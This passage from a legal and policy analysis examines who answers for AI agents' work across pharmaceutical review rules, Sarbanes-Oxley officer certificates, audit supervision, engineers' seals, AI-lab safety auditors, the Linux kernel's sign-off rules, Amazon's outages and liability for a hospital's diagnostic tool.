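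The most detailed provisions on human review apply when a permitted model advises a person who makes the final decision. Under clause 3.3, a company that has tested such a model less thoroughly because a person is involved should write down that person's responsibility and monitor their training and performance "like any other manual process". Under clause 10.5, the company should also keep records of the review. Depending on how critical the work is and how well the company has tested the model, the person may have to review or test every output.

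Bhandari's article describes this as a trade in which the company can test the model less but has to show that its reviewers are consistent. The draft therefore explains how much review is enough better than the FDA's letter does. The draft also requires a model to perform at least as well as the process it replaces. To show this, a company would need to know how often its own staff make mistakes, and Drapeau believes most have never measured that.

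The trade works only if reviewers can catch what an undertested model gets wrong. The quality team in Bhandari's example could not, because it saw one rating at a time. Drapeau would test reviewers under realistic time pressure on specific failures, such as an invented reference or an altered fact. He would also qualify each reviewer for a particular system, version and task, and reassess the reviewer if any of these changed.

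The ban on language models may be dropped. The consultation drew about 1,300 comments, and the EMA, the EU's medicines agency, found support among them for allowing generative AI. It held a workshop in June and July 2026 to hear from experts on topics including accountability and human oversight, according to GMP Publishing's *Annex 22*. The EMA's *Final Minutes* (2026) of a June meeting give early 2027 as the expected publication date.

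The fate of the ban would matter a good deal to the qualified person who has to answer for the final decision, though Drapeau argues that it hardly matters because someone will have to answer for that decision either way. The ban stops a company from using a reviewer's signature to justify putting a language model into critical work. If it is dropped, the reviewer could become the main safeguard against a model that the company can neither freeze nor fully test. Drapeau also notes that the draft never mentions agents. If the final version allows them, a company will still need to know whether "every output" includes the steps an agent takes before anyone sees a finished document.

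## Certificates signed by company officers, auditors and engineers

Someone at Purolea with enough time and expertise could have reviewed every document its AI agents wrote, but the finance chief of a large company cannot recheck the millions of transactions behind its accounts. Audit partners and the engineers who seal plans for large buildings are in a similar position. The rules on their signatures are therefore written for signers who delegate much of the work to other people, and they cover how a signer may rely on that work more directly than Rule 11 does.

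### What chief executives and finance chiefs certify

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002 after accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom, whose chief executives denied knowing that the accounts were false. The Act covers companies that file regular reports with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Their chief executives and finance chiefs must sign certificates with every quarterly and annual report.

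The main certificate comes from section 302 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which GovInfo's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade* reproduces. Each signing officer states that they have reviewed the report and that, based on their knowledge, it contains no untrue or misleading statement of a material fact and fairly presents the company's finances.

The officers then state that they are responsible for establishing and maintaining internal controls, the procedures by which a company produces and checks its figures. They also state that they have designed the controls so that important information reaches the officers, have evaluated whether the controls work, and have told the auditors and the board's audit committee about any significant weaknesses.

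The words "based on the officer's knowledge" qualify the statements about the report's content but not the ones about controls. An officer can honestly make the first kind of statement if she knew of no error in the accounts, but to say honestly that she evaluated the controls, she must have done so. The SEC's version of the certificate lets officers state that others designed the controls under their supervision, so officers can delegate the design but must still supervise it.

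Suppose a company has an AI agent match every supplier's invoice to an order and a delivery record before payment. After an update, the agent starts approving invoices that have no delivery record. All the suppliers happen to be honest, so the accounts are correct. The finance chief's statement about the report's contents is true, but her statement that she evaluated the controls may be false if nobody tested the agent.

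The company may also have a "material weakness", which the SEC defines as a control problem that creates a reasonable possibility that a material error in the accounts will go undetected. For example, a company might pay $400 million of invoices a quarter, with the agent approving 2% of that amount, or $8 million, without delivery records. If an error of $5 million would be material, this could be a material weakness even if no error occurred.

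In 2014 the SEC charged two officers of QSGI, a computer equipment company, over statements of this kind in its 2008 annual report. According to the SEC, the report falsely stated that the chief executive had helped assess the controls, and both officers had hidden problems with the inventory controls from the auditors.

### Penalties for a false certificate

Section 906 requires a second certificate, in which the officers state that the report meets the legal requirements and fairly presents the company's finances in all important respects, according to PolicyRisk's *Failure of corporate officers to certify financial reports*. Signing a false one is a crime only if the officer knew that the report fell short, which can be hard to prove. All five former finance chiefs of the hospital company HealthSouth pleaded guilty to crimes connected with its accounting fraud, but in 2005 a jury acquitted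 its chief executive, Richard Scrushy, who said that they had deceived him.

In *SEC v. Jensen* (2016), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, held that the SEC can bring a civil case against officers who sign a false section 302 certificate, and not only against those who fail to sign one. The SEC had accused the chief executive and finance chief of Basin Water, a water treatment company, of reporting revenue that the company had not earned. The court reasoned that officers need a sufficient basis for believing that what they certify is accurate. It sent the case back for a jury trial without deciding whether the two men had such a basis.

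*Jensen* also interpreted section 304, which makes the two officers repay bonuses and profits on company shares if the company has to correct its accounts because of misconduct. The section does not specify whose misconduct, and the Ninth Circuit held that the officers must repay even if it was someone else's.

| Rule | What triggers it | What the officer must have known or done | Possible consequence |
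|---|---|---|---|
| Section 302 | A missing or false certificate | Needs a sufficient basis for the certificate, according to *Jensen* | Civil case by the SEC |
| Section 906, knowing | A false certificate | Knew the report fell short | Up to $1 million and 10 years in prison |
| Section 906, willful | A false certificate | Knew the report fell short and signed willfully | Up to $5 million and 20 years in prison |
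| Section 304 | Accounts corrected because of misconduct | Nothing, according to *Jensen* | Repayment of bonuses and share profits from the 12 months after the accounts first came out |

FindLaw's *Failure of corporate officers to certify financial reports* gives the prison terms and fines under section 906. That section requires proof of knowledge, so an officer who trusted a faulty AI agent in good faith is safe from prison under it, whereas a court can convict a drug company manager without such proof. The officer might still lose a year's bonus under section 304, but that section requires misconduct as well as an error, so a malfunction that nobody could have prevented would probably not be enough.

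### Certificates collected from subordinates

Officers usually rely partly on sub-certificates when they sign. Before each report, the heads of divisions and departments sign statements that their own figures are right and that they have reported any problems. EY's *Optimizing your sub-certification process for resilience and disruption* (2026) calls these statements central to how companies now comply with the Act. They help show that an officer asked the right people but do not transfer the officer's responsibility. They are also worth little if each manager signs only because the people below have signed.

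An AI agent cannot usefully sign for the figures it produces. Sampath (2026) goes a little too far in arguing that when a model proposes journal entries or drafts explanations of the figures, the officer who signs has nobody to turn to who can explain them. For decades, accounting software has produced figures that nobody recalculates, and officers trust them because someone tested the software and controlled changes to it. Testing and change control are harder with an AI agent because it may treat two identical invoices differently, and a supplier may update the model without the finance department noticing. But a manager can still account for the figures if she knows which version of the agent ran, how it performed in tests and what happened to the items it could not resolve. Her sub-certificate should probably include those facts instead of just stating that the figures are correct.

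Keeping a record of what the agents did is not enough. KPMG's *When AI moves from assistant to actor* (2026) points out that logged communication between agents makes their decisions easier to trace but still needs oversight and testing before it counts as a control. Human reviewers have a similar problem. PCAOB staff warned auditors in 2013 that a signature showing that a manager reviewed something is little evidence, by itself, that the review would have caught an error. (The PCAOB, or Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, regulates the auditors of American public companies.)

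The SEC has not set rules on how to test an AI agent for this purpose. Michal Dusza, one of its deputy chief accountants, said in June 2026 that AI was changing too quickly for prescriptive rules, according to Thomson Reuters. For now, companies have to rely on existing guidance on internal controls, which gives officers flexibility but no assurance that a court would find their testing sufficient.

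### Supervising an audit

An outside auditor gives an independent opinion on whether a company's accounts are fairly stated. American auditors of larger companies also give an opinion on internal controls. The engagement partner at the audit firm has primary responsibility for the work. Under the PCAOB's supervision standard, the partner may have experienced colleagues help with supervision but remains responsible for it. Supervisors must tell team members what to do, have them raise significant problems, and review whether they did the work, whether it achieved its purpose and whether the results support their conclusions.

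How closely the partner must supervise depends partly on the risk of error and on each team member's knowledge and skill. This resembles the sliding scale the Court of Appeal described in *Mazur*. A partner can check a manager with fifteen years' experience less closely than a trainee. An AI agent has no comparable work history to judge it by, so the firm would need test results for the particular task.

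For example, an audit team might have an AI agent compare 3,000 leases with the company's records. The agent passes 2,970 and flags 30, which a junior auditor carefully resolves. The partner reads the junior's notes and finds nothing wrong. But the notes cover only the 30 flagged leases, and nobody read the other 2,970, so the notes do not support a conclusion about all 3,000. As with the drug maker's batch records, someone also needs to examine a sample of what the agent passed.

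Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, the PCAOB can penalise a firm or a supervisor for failing to reasonably supervise an "associated person", but only if that person broke a rule. An AI agent is not a person, so this provision would not apply if the agent alone was at fault. This gap matters less because the PCAOB can also discipline the partner directly for breaking its supervision standard.

### What audit regulators have said about AI

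The PCAOB had not written a standard for AI agents by late 2026. The accountants' society CalCPA says AI tools are widely deployed but still governed mostly by older standards. Amendments that the PCAOB adopted in 2024 cover only how auditors should follow up on items that software has selected for investigation.

Board members have mostly talked about AI in general terms. Jaeger (2025) reports that Christina Ho, then on the board, discussed how its standards should evolve with technology. King & Spalding's *PCAOB Acting Chair Botic Delivers Remarks at the AICPA Conference* (2025) summarises a December 2025 speech in which the acting chair, George Botic, raised the increased use of AI. The board got new leadership in early 2026 and asked the public what it should work on. Bloomberg Law's *Audit Board Pressed to Redesign Oversight for AI, Fraud Risks* (2026) reports that dozens of replies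 put AI near the top of the list. In July the board appointed twelve people to advise on modernising its inspections, and the Center for Audit Quality (2026) lists automation and AI as one of their three subjects.

In June 2025, the UK's Financial Reporting Council published guidance on how auditors should document their use of AI tools, though it added no new requirements. The Council also reviewed how the six largest audit firms approve automated tools, including AI, and found that the firms did not formally monitor the tools' effect on audit quality. A firm that has not measured this effect will find it hard to justify lighter review of an agent's work.

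At discussions on technology held by the international body that writes auditing standards, participants broadly agreed that its existing quality management standards provide a strong foundation, the Center for Audit Quality reported in February 2026. That is reasonable on the question of who is responsible, because the partner answers for the audit in any case. But the standards give the partner little help in deciding how many of the 2,970 leases to read.

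### Could an auditor share responsibility with a software supplier?

American auditors can sometimes divide responsibility for an audit with another accounting firm. If the other firm audited a subsidiary, the lead auditor may say so in its report and state how much of the group that firm covered, for instance 15% of total assets. Investors can then see that the lead auditor's opinion relies on the other firm for that part. The other firm must be independent and licensed, and it issues its own audit report.

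By contrast, the international standard on group audits, which the UK has adopted with additions, keeps the group auditor solely responsible for the opinion. The group auditor may not mention the other firm in its report unless the law requires it. Even then, the report must state that the mention does not reduce the group auditor's responsibility.

The American exception does not help an auditor who relies on an AI agent, because the agent's supplier is not an accounting firm and has not issued an opinion on any part of the accounts. The PCAOB's rules on outsourced services suggest that an expert review of the agent would not fill this gap. Many companies have an outside firm run their payroll, and that firm's own auditor may report on whether its controls work. The company's auditor can use this report as evidence but cannot divide responsibility with the person who wrote it, because the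 payroll firm's auditor examined controls and not any portion of the company's accounts. A review of an AI agent would have the same limitation.

This limit protects investors. When auditors divide responsibility, each part of the accounts still has an auditor who has formed an opinion on it and can be sued or disciplined over it. If the lead auditor could assign 15% of its work to software, nobody would have formed an opinion on that 15%. The audit firm could still negotiate an indemnity from the supplier or sue it for breach of contract, but that would only change who bears the loss, not who is responsible to investors.

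The audit firm normally bears more of the cost than the individual partner. In the UK, a named partner signs the audit report on the firm's behalf, but under the Companies Act 2006, being named does not create any additional civil liability. American firms sign in their own name and identify the partner in a separate filing with the PCAOB. In both countries, the partner can also face professional discipline.

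### The engineer's seal

American states require a licensed professional engineer to seal the plans for many kinds of construction. The engineer must have been in "responsible charge" of the work, which the model law for state licensing boards defines as "direct control and personal supervision". The National Society of Professional Engineers' (NSPE) code of ethics also forbids engineers to sign plans that were not prepared under their direction and control. Under NSPE policy, reviewing finished drawings is not enough if the engineer took no part in developing the design.

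The rules for engineers are stricter in one way than those for company officers and auditors. An engineer who receives a finished design from an AI agent, checks it and finds no mistakes may still not be allowed to seal it. A finance chief, by contrast, can certify accounts that her staff prepared before she joined the company, provided she evaluates the controls and has a sufficient basis for signing.

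The 1981 collapse of two walkways at the Hyatt Regency hotel in Kansas City, which killed 114 people, shows why involvement in the design matters. In the original design, both walkways hung separately from the same long steel rods, which were attached to the roof. The steel fabricator proposed replacing each long rod with two shorter ones, so that the lower walkway hung from the upper one. This roughly doubled the load on the connections between the upper walkway's beams and the rods. The engineering firm approved the fabricator's drawings, but nobody calculated whether the connections could carry the load.

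The engineers argued that the fabricator was customarily responsible for designing the connections. In 1988 the Missouri Court of Appeals upheld the decision to revoke both engineers' licences. One of them, Jack Gillum, had sealed the structural drawings but left most of the work to a colleague. His seal made him responsible for that work even though he had delegated it. An engineer who assumes that an AI agent has calculated every connection makes the same kind of mistake, but has no fabricator to share the blame.

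Under Florida's more practical test of responsible charge, the engineer must personally make the engineering decisions, or review and approve proposed decisions before anyone carries them out, and must consider alternatives. The engineer should also be able to answer detailed questions about those decisions. An AI agent could therefore propose three foundation designs, as long as the engineer understood the differences and chose among them. An engineer who could only explain that the software had recommended one of them would not meet the test.

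Florida also requires engineers who take over another engineer's sealed plans to be able to show that they have redone all the work behind them, including the calculations, though they do not have to redraw the plans. If a state applied this rule to AI designs, an engineer could seal a design without having directed the work on it, but would lose much of the time the AI had saved.

The NSPE's Board of Ethical Review considered AI directly in Case 24-02, a hypothetical case about an environmental engineer. The engineer used an AI tool to draft a report on a contaminant and thoroughly checked the report's facts. The engineer then used a new AI drafting tool to produce plans for changes to groundwater infrastructure, reviewed them only at a high level and sealed them. The client found that the plans had wrong dimensions and lacked safety features that local regulations required.

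The board found that the engineer had failed to maintain responsible charge of the plans, and separately criticised the engineer for putting the client's confidential information into a public AI tool. It did not consider the use of either tool unethical in itself. The opinion does not bind the state boards that license engineers. The case is also an easy one, because a cursory review of plans with serious errors would be inadequate under any of these rules. It would be harder if the engineer had reviewed the AI design thoroughly and found nothing wrong. The NSPE's policy suggests that even then the engineer may not seal the design without also having directed it as it developed.

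### The auditors that AI companies have promised to hire

On September 29, 2026, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on the safety of advanced AI models. They were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, it describes four layers of checking:

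- Internal controls monitor what the models can do and whether they behave as intended.
- An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are working.
- An independent committee of the board receives reports from the others and oversees the response.

This closely resembles the system for company accounts, except that none of the four layers is a certificate in which a named officer vouches for the controls. The executives signed the accord itself, but they were promising to set up controls, not stating that the controls work. The accord creates no new regulatory requirements. President Trump called it morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves.

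In December the companies agreed to hire their external auditors by the end of the month and to have minimum standards for their controls by January 31, 2027. Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that no date has been set for the auditors to finish. An auditor hired in December may therefore have no agreed standards to test against until the end of January.

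The auditors' task is also unclear. Under the accord, they are to assess whether a company's controls are working. But according to the White House's December statement, quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the companies will hire an auditor "to monitor model safety". Monitoring a model is a continuing job, much closer to operating a control than to auditing one. Auditors of company accounts generally may not do both for the same client, because they would be judging their own work.

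The accord does not define who is qualified to be an auditor, what makes one independent or how to handle conflicts of interest. Avani Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, warns that two companies could therefore meet the same commitment with assessments of very different quality. Desai's firm sells AI assessments and would benefit from stricter requirements, but the accord does leave these matters undefined. An Illinois law that requires AI developers to have audits raises a similar problem. The column in *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* (Bramwell, 2026) argues that the law describes a profession that does not yet exist. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* adds that a badly designed system of outside assessment could protect AI companies more than the public.

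If one of these auditors carelessly passed a dangerous model, the company that hired it could sue for breach of contract, subject to any limits in the contract. Other people would have to rely mainly on negligence law. In California, where several of the six companies are based, the outcome could depend on the type of harm. The state's Supreme Court held in *Bily v. Arthur Young* (1992) that auditors of accounts generally owe a duty of care only to their client, not to investors who lose money. But in *Hanberry v. Hearst* (1969), a California appeals court allowed a woman who slipped in a pair of shoes to sue the magazine publisher that had given the shoes its seal of approval. In a comparable English case from 1998, the Court of Appeal held that an inspector who certified a light aircraft as fit to fly owed a duty of care to a passenger injured when it crashed.

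Someone physically injured by an AI system might therefore have a claim against a careless auditor, while a business that lost money probably would not. The injured person would still have to show that the auditor's mistake caused the harm, which would be difficult if the auditor had examined only the company's procedures and never tested the model.

The Sarbanes-Oxley certificates could apply to part of what the companies say about their audits. Meta, Nvidia and Google's parent company file annual reports with the SEC. If one of them reported that an outside auditor had found its safety controls effective, and the statement was material and false, the officers' certificate would cover that statement to investors, but it would not certify that the company's models were safe.

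The auditors may also delegate their own work to AI agents. *Cherry Hill Advisory touts AI agent-led EQAs* (Gaetano, 2026) reports that one firm already uses a team made up mostly of AI agents to perform the external quality assessments it sells, which are outside reviews of a company's internal audit department. The accord's published terms do not appear to prevent an auditor from doing the same. If the auditor used a model from the company under review, that company would have built part of its own audit, and the model could have the same blind spots as the system it was checking.

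## Approving AI-written code: the Linux kernel and Amazon

Company officers, auditors and engineers sign off on work under statutes or licensing rules. Most people who approve code don't need a licence, so software projects and companies write their own approval rules. AI agents already write, test and review code in large volumes, which has put those rules under strain.

### How a change gets into a program

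A developer who wants to change a shared program edits a copy and sends her changes to the people in charge. In most companies she does this by opening a "pull request" on a site such as GitHub. Automated tests run on the change, and other developers read it, comment and ask for corrections. When someone with the necessary authority approves the change, it is merged into the main version.

The Linux kernel is the core of the operating system on Android phones and most web servers. Its developers email their changes, called patches, first to the maintainer of the part affected, such as networking. Maintainers pass accepted patches up towards Linus Torvalds, who started the project and has the final say. Very few patches go to him directly.

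### What the Signed-off-by line certifies

Everyone who helps to write a kernel patch or passes it on adds a line that begins "Signed-off-by" and gives their name. The Linux kernel documentation's *Submitting patches* explains that this line certifies a short text called the Developer Certificate of Origin. The signer states that at least one of these is true:

- She wrote the patch, at least in part, and has the right to submit it under the file's open-source licence.
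- To the best of her knowledge, the patch builds on earlier work whose licence lets her submit it.
- Someone who certified the patch gave it to her, and she has not changed it.

She also accepts that the project will keep a public record of her contribution and sign-off indefinitely.

The certificate is meant to show where each piece of code came from, and it does not state that the code works. The kernel project introduced it in 2004, after the software company SCO sued IBM over code it said IBM had wrongly put into Linux. A developer's certificate is still true if her own untested patch crashes thousands of servers, but it is false if she copied a flawless patch from her employer's secret code without permission. A lawyer's signature under Rule 11, by contrast, concerns the content of the brief.

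Other lines deal with the patch's quality. "Acked-by" records that someone has at least looked at the patch and accepts it. By adding "Reviewed-by", a person states that they carried out a technical review, but they give no warranty that the patch will work unless they say so separately.

### The kernel's rules on AI

At a summit in late 2025, the kernel's maintainers agreed that a human must be accountable for every patch, that contributors should disclose their tools, and that purely machine-generated submissions were not welcome. The resulting policy came out with Linux 7.0, according to It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (2026).

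The Linux kernel document *AI Coding Assistants* forbids AI agents from adding a Signed-off-by line, because "only humans can legally certify" the Certificate of Origin. The human who submits the patch must review all the AI-generated code, make sure it complies with the licence, add their own sign-off and take full responsibility. *Kernel Guidelines for Tool-Generated Content* requires contributors to understand and be able to defend everything they submit. If they can't, a maintainer may reject the patches without a detailed review.

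These duties go beyond what the certificate covers. A developer who signs an AI's patch without reading it has broken the project's rules but has not necessarily certified anything false. Reading the patch may also do little to help her check what she does certify, because if the model reproduced someone else's code from memory, the copied lines would look like any others.

The project also has a procedure for AI tools that look for bugs. The tool should try to trigger the bug, write a fix, test it and state clearly what it could not test. It must leave the result for a person to review and must never send anything itself. The reason given in the documentation is that maintainers waste too much time on unverified reports. Like the Sixth Circuit's order to produce a copy of every cited authority, this procedure moves some of the checking back to the submitter.

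The disclosure rule has been less stable. The original policy called for contributors to add an "Assisted-by" tag naming the AI model. Brauner (2026) shortened it to "LLM" in July, complaining that model names gave software companies free advertising. The next day another developer, Jeff Layton, proposed dropping the tag because not everyone used it and it was unclear what the information was for. Pinchart (2026) replied that the separate guidelines would still require disclosure. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior maintainer, opposed dropping the tag, saying he already found it useful for many patches.

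*Linux Kernel Drops AI Tag Requirement, Uses Meta AI For Code Reviews* (Posch, 2026) reports that by October the maintainers had decided to drop the tag. They still want to know how a contributor made a patch, but in the cover letter (the email that introduces a set of patches) instead of the changelog stored with the code. *Corporate Linux* (LPAR, 2026), a critical blog post, objects that it will be hard to tell whether AI-generated code caused a later defect. Dropping the tag does make the risk harder to measure, although the measurement would have been flawed because some contributors left the tag off. The change does not affect who is responsible, because a human must still sign off. The Fifth Circuit made a similar choice when it rejected a separate AI certificate and relied on the duties lawyers already had.

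Torvalds opposes banning AI coding tools, according to Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules* (2026). The kernel project now also uses AI to review patches, but the AI does not sign for them. Posch reports that the project runs several leading models on each patch to filter out invented problems. This should help, though different models can make the same mistakes.

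### What Amazon did after its outages

In March 2026 Amazon's retail website had several serious outages within a week. One lasted six hours and stopped customers from checking out, opening their accounts or seeing prices, according to Wharton's *Governing AI Agents*. Amazon called a large group of engineers to a "deep dive" meeting. The Financial Times obtained the briefing note, which Ars Technica's *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes* (2026) quotes. The note described a "trend of incidents" with a "high blast radius", meaning that each failure affected many other systems or customers, and listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors.

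The Financial Times reported that junior and mid-level engineers would now need a senior engineer's sign-off for any AI-assisted change. The Decoder points out that Amazon had always reviewed code, so only the special approval for AI's work was new. TechRadar's *Amazon is making even senior engineers get code signed off* reports that the requirement also covers senior engineers, and some accounts said that two people had to review every change. *Amazon Implements 90-Day Code Safety Reset after AI-Related Incidents*, a post on the partisan blog Legal Insurrection, says the measures last 90 days.

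Amazon disputed much of this. According to Fortune (2026), the company said that only one of the incidents involved AI tools and none involved AI-written code. It described the meeting as a routine weekly review and denied introducing new approval requirements for engineers. The Financial Times had seen two versions of the meeting document, and the later one no longer mentioned AI-assisted changes. So someone at Amazon had clearly suspected AI's involvement, though the suspicion may have been wrong. The reported approval rules and their 90-day limit come from press accounts that Amazon at least partly rejects.

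In the one incident that Amazon attributed partly to AI, an AI agent drew a wrong conclusion from an outdated internal wiki, and an engineer followed its advice. The change could therefore be "AI-assisted" even though no AI wrote the code. According to Tessl, Amazon had described earlier disruptions involving AI tools at its cloud business, AWS, as "user error, not AI error". That fairly describes who had the duty to check, but it does not explain why the engineer trusted the agent's advice.

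A sign-off rule for AI-written code would not have covered this change. A rule for all AI-assisted changes would have caught the problem only if the engineer had mentioned the advice and the reviewer had questioned the assumption behind code that might have looked sensible. At Pinsent Masons, Poulton approved an invented rule because she assumed that a junior colleague had found it. A senior engineer who happened to know that the wiki was out of date might do better, which is a good reason to want someone with experience of the system.

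### What happened to review when output doubled

The best evidence on how well approval works when AI writes large amounts of code comes from a mid-sized software firm. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at the firm from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the firm's technology chief announced that engineers should double their output, measured in merged pull requests per engineer, within a year.

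The firm reached its target in the tenth month. By then, AI had written about 90% of the pull requests. The total number of pull requests had grown 3.1-fold but the number of reviewers only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle.

| | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21 | 44 |
| Share with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a written comment from a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |
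| Share that a human approved without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| Share with an automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, while the number she approved without comment roughly doubled. Some of those approvals may have followed a careful reading that found no problems, but the firm's records don't distinguish them from approvals by reviewers who never opened the file.

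Review also became slower where people still did it thoroughly. After the target was announced, AI-written pull requests took about 20% longer from the first human review to the final decision than other pull requests of similar size by the same author in the same month. Among pull requests with a written human comment, the slowest tenth took at least 63 hours from first edit to merge before the surge. That threshold peaked at about 114 hours and was still around 73 in 2026. The firm's overall times recovered only because more pull requests bypassed this kind of review. Late in the study, the firm began letting software approve some pull requests automatically.

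The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change fell slightly, and developers were not disproportionately busy fixing bugs after merging AI-written code. He et al. interpret this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but they warn that these measures miss many defects, outages and long-term maintenance problems. The number of reversals per developer still rose about 1.4-fold, because there was so much more code. The reversal rate is also a poor guide to rare disasters, since it would barely rise if one change in 100,000 took down the checkout page for six hours.

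### Can a sign-off rule survive that volume?

Suppose a team with eight junior and mid-level engineers and two seniors adopts the rule that the Financial Times described. If each of the eight makes 44 changes a month and 90% are AI-written, the seniors have to approve about 317 changes a month. Over 20 working days, that is about eight a day for each senior, or four hours of review at half an hour per change. At the earlier rate of 21 changes per engineer a month, reviewing every change, AI-written or not, would have taken each senior about two hours a day.

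Reviewers would probably still comply with the rule formally, because the software can refuse to merge a change until someone clicks "approve". The danger is that they would spend two minutes on a review instead of half an hour. According to Tessl, Amazon had also cut around 30,000 corporate jobs in late 2025 and early 2026, and engineers were among the groups heavily affected. The cuts probably made experienced reviewers harder to find.

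A company could keep the rule meaningful by applying it to fewer changes. He and colleagues recommend setting targets for the coverage and depth of review, and deciding in advance which changes can go ahead without a human. For example, a retailer might require two people to review changes to its payment system and let an AI reviewer approve new wording on a help page. This resembles the sliding scale in *Mazur*. However, a small edit to a settings file can look harmless and still bring down the whole site, so the company has to classify changes by what they could break, not by their length.

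The kernel project also has the advantage of having no output quota, so its maintainers don't fall behind on a target when they reject a patch that the submitter cannot explain. In the firm that He and colleagues studied, every rejection counted against a colleague's progress towards the official target. A 90-day rule like the one attributed to Amazon could give a company time to build better tests, but if output is still rising, reviewers will face a longer queue when the rule ends.

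### Who pays when approved code fails

A sign-off mainly determines who has to explain a mistake to the rest of the company or project. A senior engineer who approved a disastrous change may lose a promotion or her job, but customers will rarely have a claim against her personally. Their rights depend mostly on their contract with the company.

The kernel's licence, version 2 of the GNU General Public License, excludes any warranty as far as the law allows and leaves the user with "the entire risk" as to the software's quality and performance. If a faulty patch crashes an online shop's server, the shop can't expect compensation from the volunteer who signed off on it, even if an AI agent wrote the patch and the volunteer never read it. A shop that pays a company for a supported version of Linux may have better rights under its contract with that company.

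Commercial contracts usually limit liability too. AWS's standard terms, for instance, offer credits against future bills for some kinds of downtime and cap what the company has to pay. Negligence law seldom offers another way to recover purely financial losses, as the investors in *Bily* discovered. A court would probably not compensate a shopper who could not check out for six hours.

These terms have limits. In England, a business cannot use a contract or notice to exclude liability for death or injury caused by its negligence, and product liability law may cover some defective software whatever its licence says. Internal approvals are useful evidence in such cases. If a hospital's dosing software injured a patient, her lawyer would want to know how long the engineer who approved the last update had spent reviewing it. If the engineer was careless and owed the patient a duty of care, the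 engineer's employer would be vicariously liable.

A customer can also turn an internal rule into a legal obligation by writing it into the contract. If a bank's software supplier promises that two qualified people will review every change, and one approval comes from an AI agent, the supplier has broken its promise even if the code is perfect. The bank may struggle to prove any loss, but it could negotiate a right to end the contract.

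## Liability when there is no human wrongdoer: the hospital's diagnostic tool and Workday's screening software

A patient injured by a faulty software update may be able to show that an engineer approved it carelessly, in which case the engineer's employer is liable. But sometimes the software makes a mistake even though every engineer, doctor and manager took proper care. A&O Shearman's *AI liability* describes an example close to this problem from the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's legal statement of July 2026. An NHS trust, one of the public bodies that run hospitals in England, uses a diagnostic tool from an outside company, and a fault in the tool harms a patient.

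### Looking for a careless employee

Suppose the tool reads a chest scan and reports that the patient's lungs are clear, although the scan shows a tumour that surgeons could have removed. By the time another hospital finds the tumour, it has spread.

The trust cannot be vicariously liable for the tool, so the patient must show that an employee was careless. That employee might be a technician who loaded the scan in the wrong format, or a manager who ignored reports that the tool was missing tumours.

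The radiologist who accepted the tool's report is the most obvious candidate for blame. Clyde & Co's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026) concludes that the Bolam test, which comes from a 1957 case, still applies to doctors who use AI. Under this test, doctors are not negligent if a responsible body of their colleagues would have accepted what they did, unless the practice has no logical basis. If radiologists generally accept that the tool can clear some scans without a second reading, the radiologist who relied on it will probably not have been negligent. So as doctors trust these tools more, patients will find it harder to identify a doctor who did anything wrong.

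### Applying Woodland to the tool

The trust's nondelegable duty gives the patient a better claim because it does not depend on an employee having been careless. The Taskforce's analysis of this duty is recent, and Mills & Reeve note that the consultation draft covered only vicarious liability.

In *Woodland*, the case about the swimming lesson, the UK Supreme Court identified five features that normally have to be present. (It set aside an older group of cases about hazards on highways and unusually dangerous work.)

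| Feature | Is it present here? |
|---|---|
| The claimant is a patient or child, or is otherwise especially vulnerable or dependent on the defendant's protection | Yes |
| An existing relationship puts the claimant in the defendant's care, so that the defendant has taken on a positive duty to protect them | Yes, if the trust is treating the patient |
| The claimant has no control over how the defendant performs that duty | Yes |
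| The defendant has delegated an integral part of the duty to a third party, along with the care of the claimant that goes with it | Disputed |
| The third party was negligent in performing that very function | Only if the supplier was careless |

The second feature excludes some patients. The Supreme Court approved an earlier decision dismissing a claim against a hospital that had sent a tissue sample to an outside laboratory, because the hospital was not treating the patient. A trust that only reads scans for a private clinic would probably not owe the clinic's patients this duty either.

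Lady Hale tested the rule by imagining three girls injured in swimming lessons. One went to a private school, one to a state school with its own instructors, and one to a state school that used a contractor. She thought an ordinary person might be perplexed if only the third girl could not sue her school. The same point applies to three patients whose scans are misread, one by an employed radiologist, one by an agency radiologist and one by an AI tool. All three went to the trust for a diagnosis and had no say in how it was made.

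### Is buying a tool the same as delegating to its supplier?

An older case about tools complicates the fourth feature. In *Davie v New Merton Board Mills* (1959), a worker was hammering a metal tool that its manufacturer had carelessly made too hard, and a splinter flew into his eye. Employers owe their workers a nondelegable duty to provide safe equipment, but the House of Lords held that the employer was not liable because it had bought the tool from a reputable source and had not delegated its duty to the manufacturer.

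Parliament reversed this result in 1969, but only for employees injured by defective equipment, and only if the defect was someone's fault. No similar Act protects patients. The trust could argue that, like the employer in *Davie*, it bought equipment from a reputable company and used it to do its own work.

The patient could reply that the metal tool helped a worker do his job, while the diagnostic tool did the radiologist's job. This argument seems convincing if the tool clears scans without a doctor looking at them, especially if the supplier runs it on its own computers and sends back the findings. In that case, the supplier is much like an outside laboratory. If the tool only highlights suspicious areas for a radiologist who reads every scan, the comparison with *Davie* is closer.

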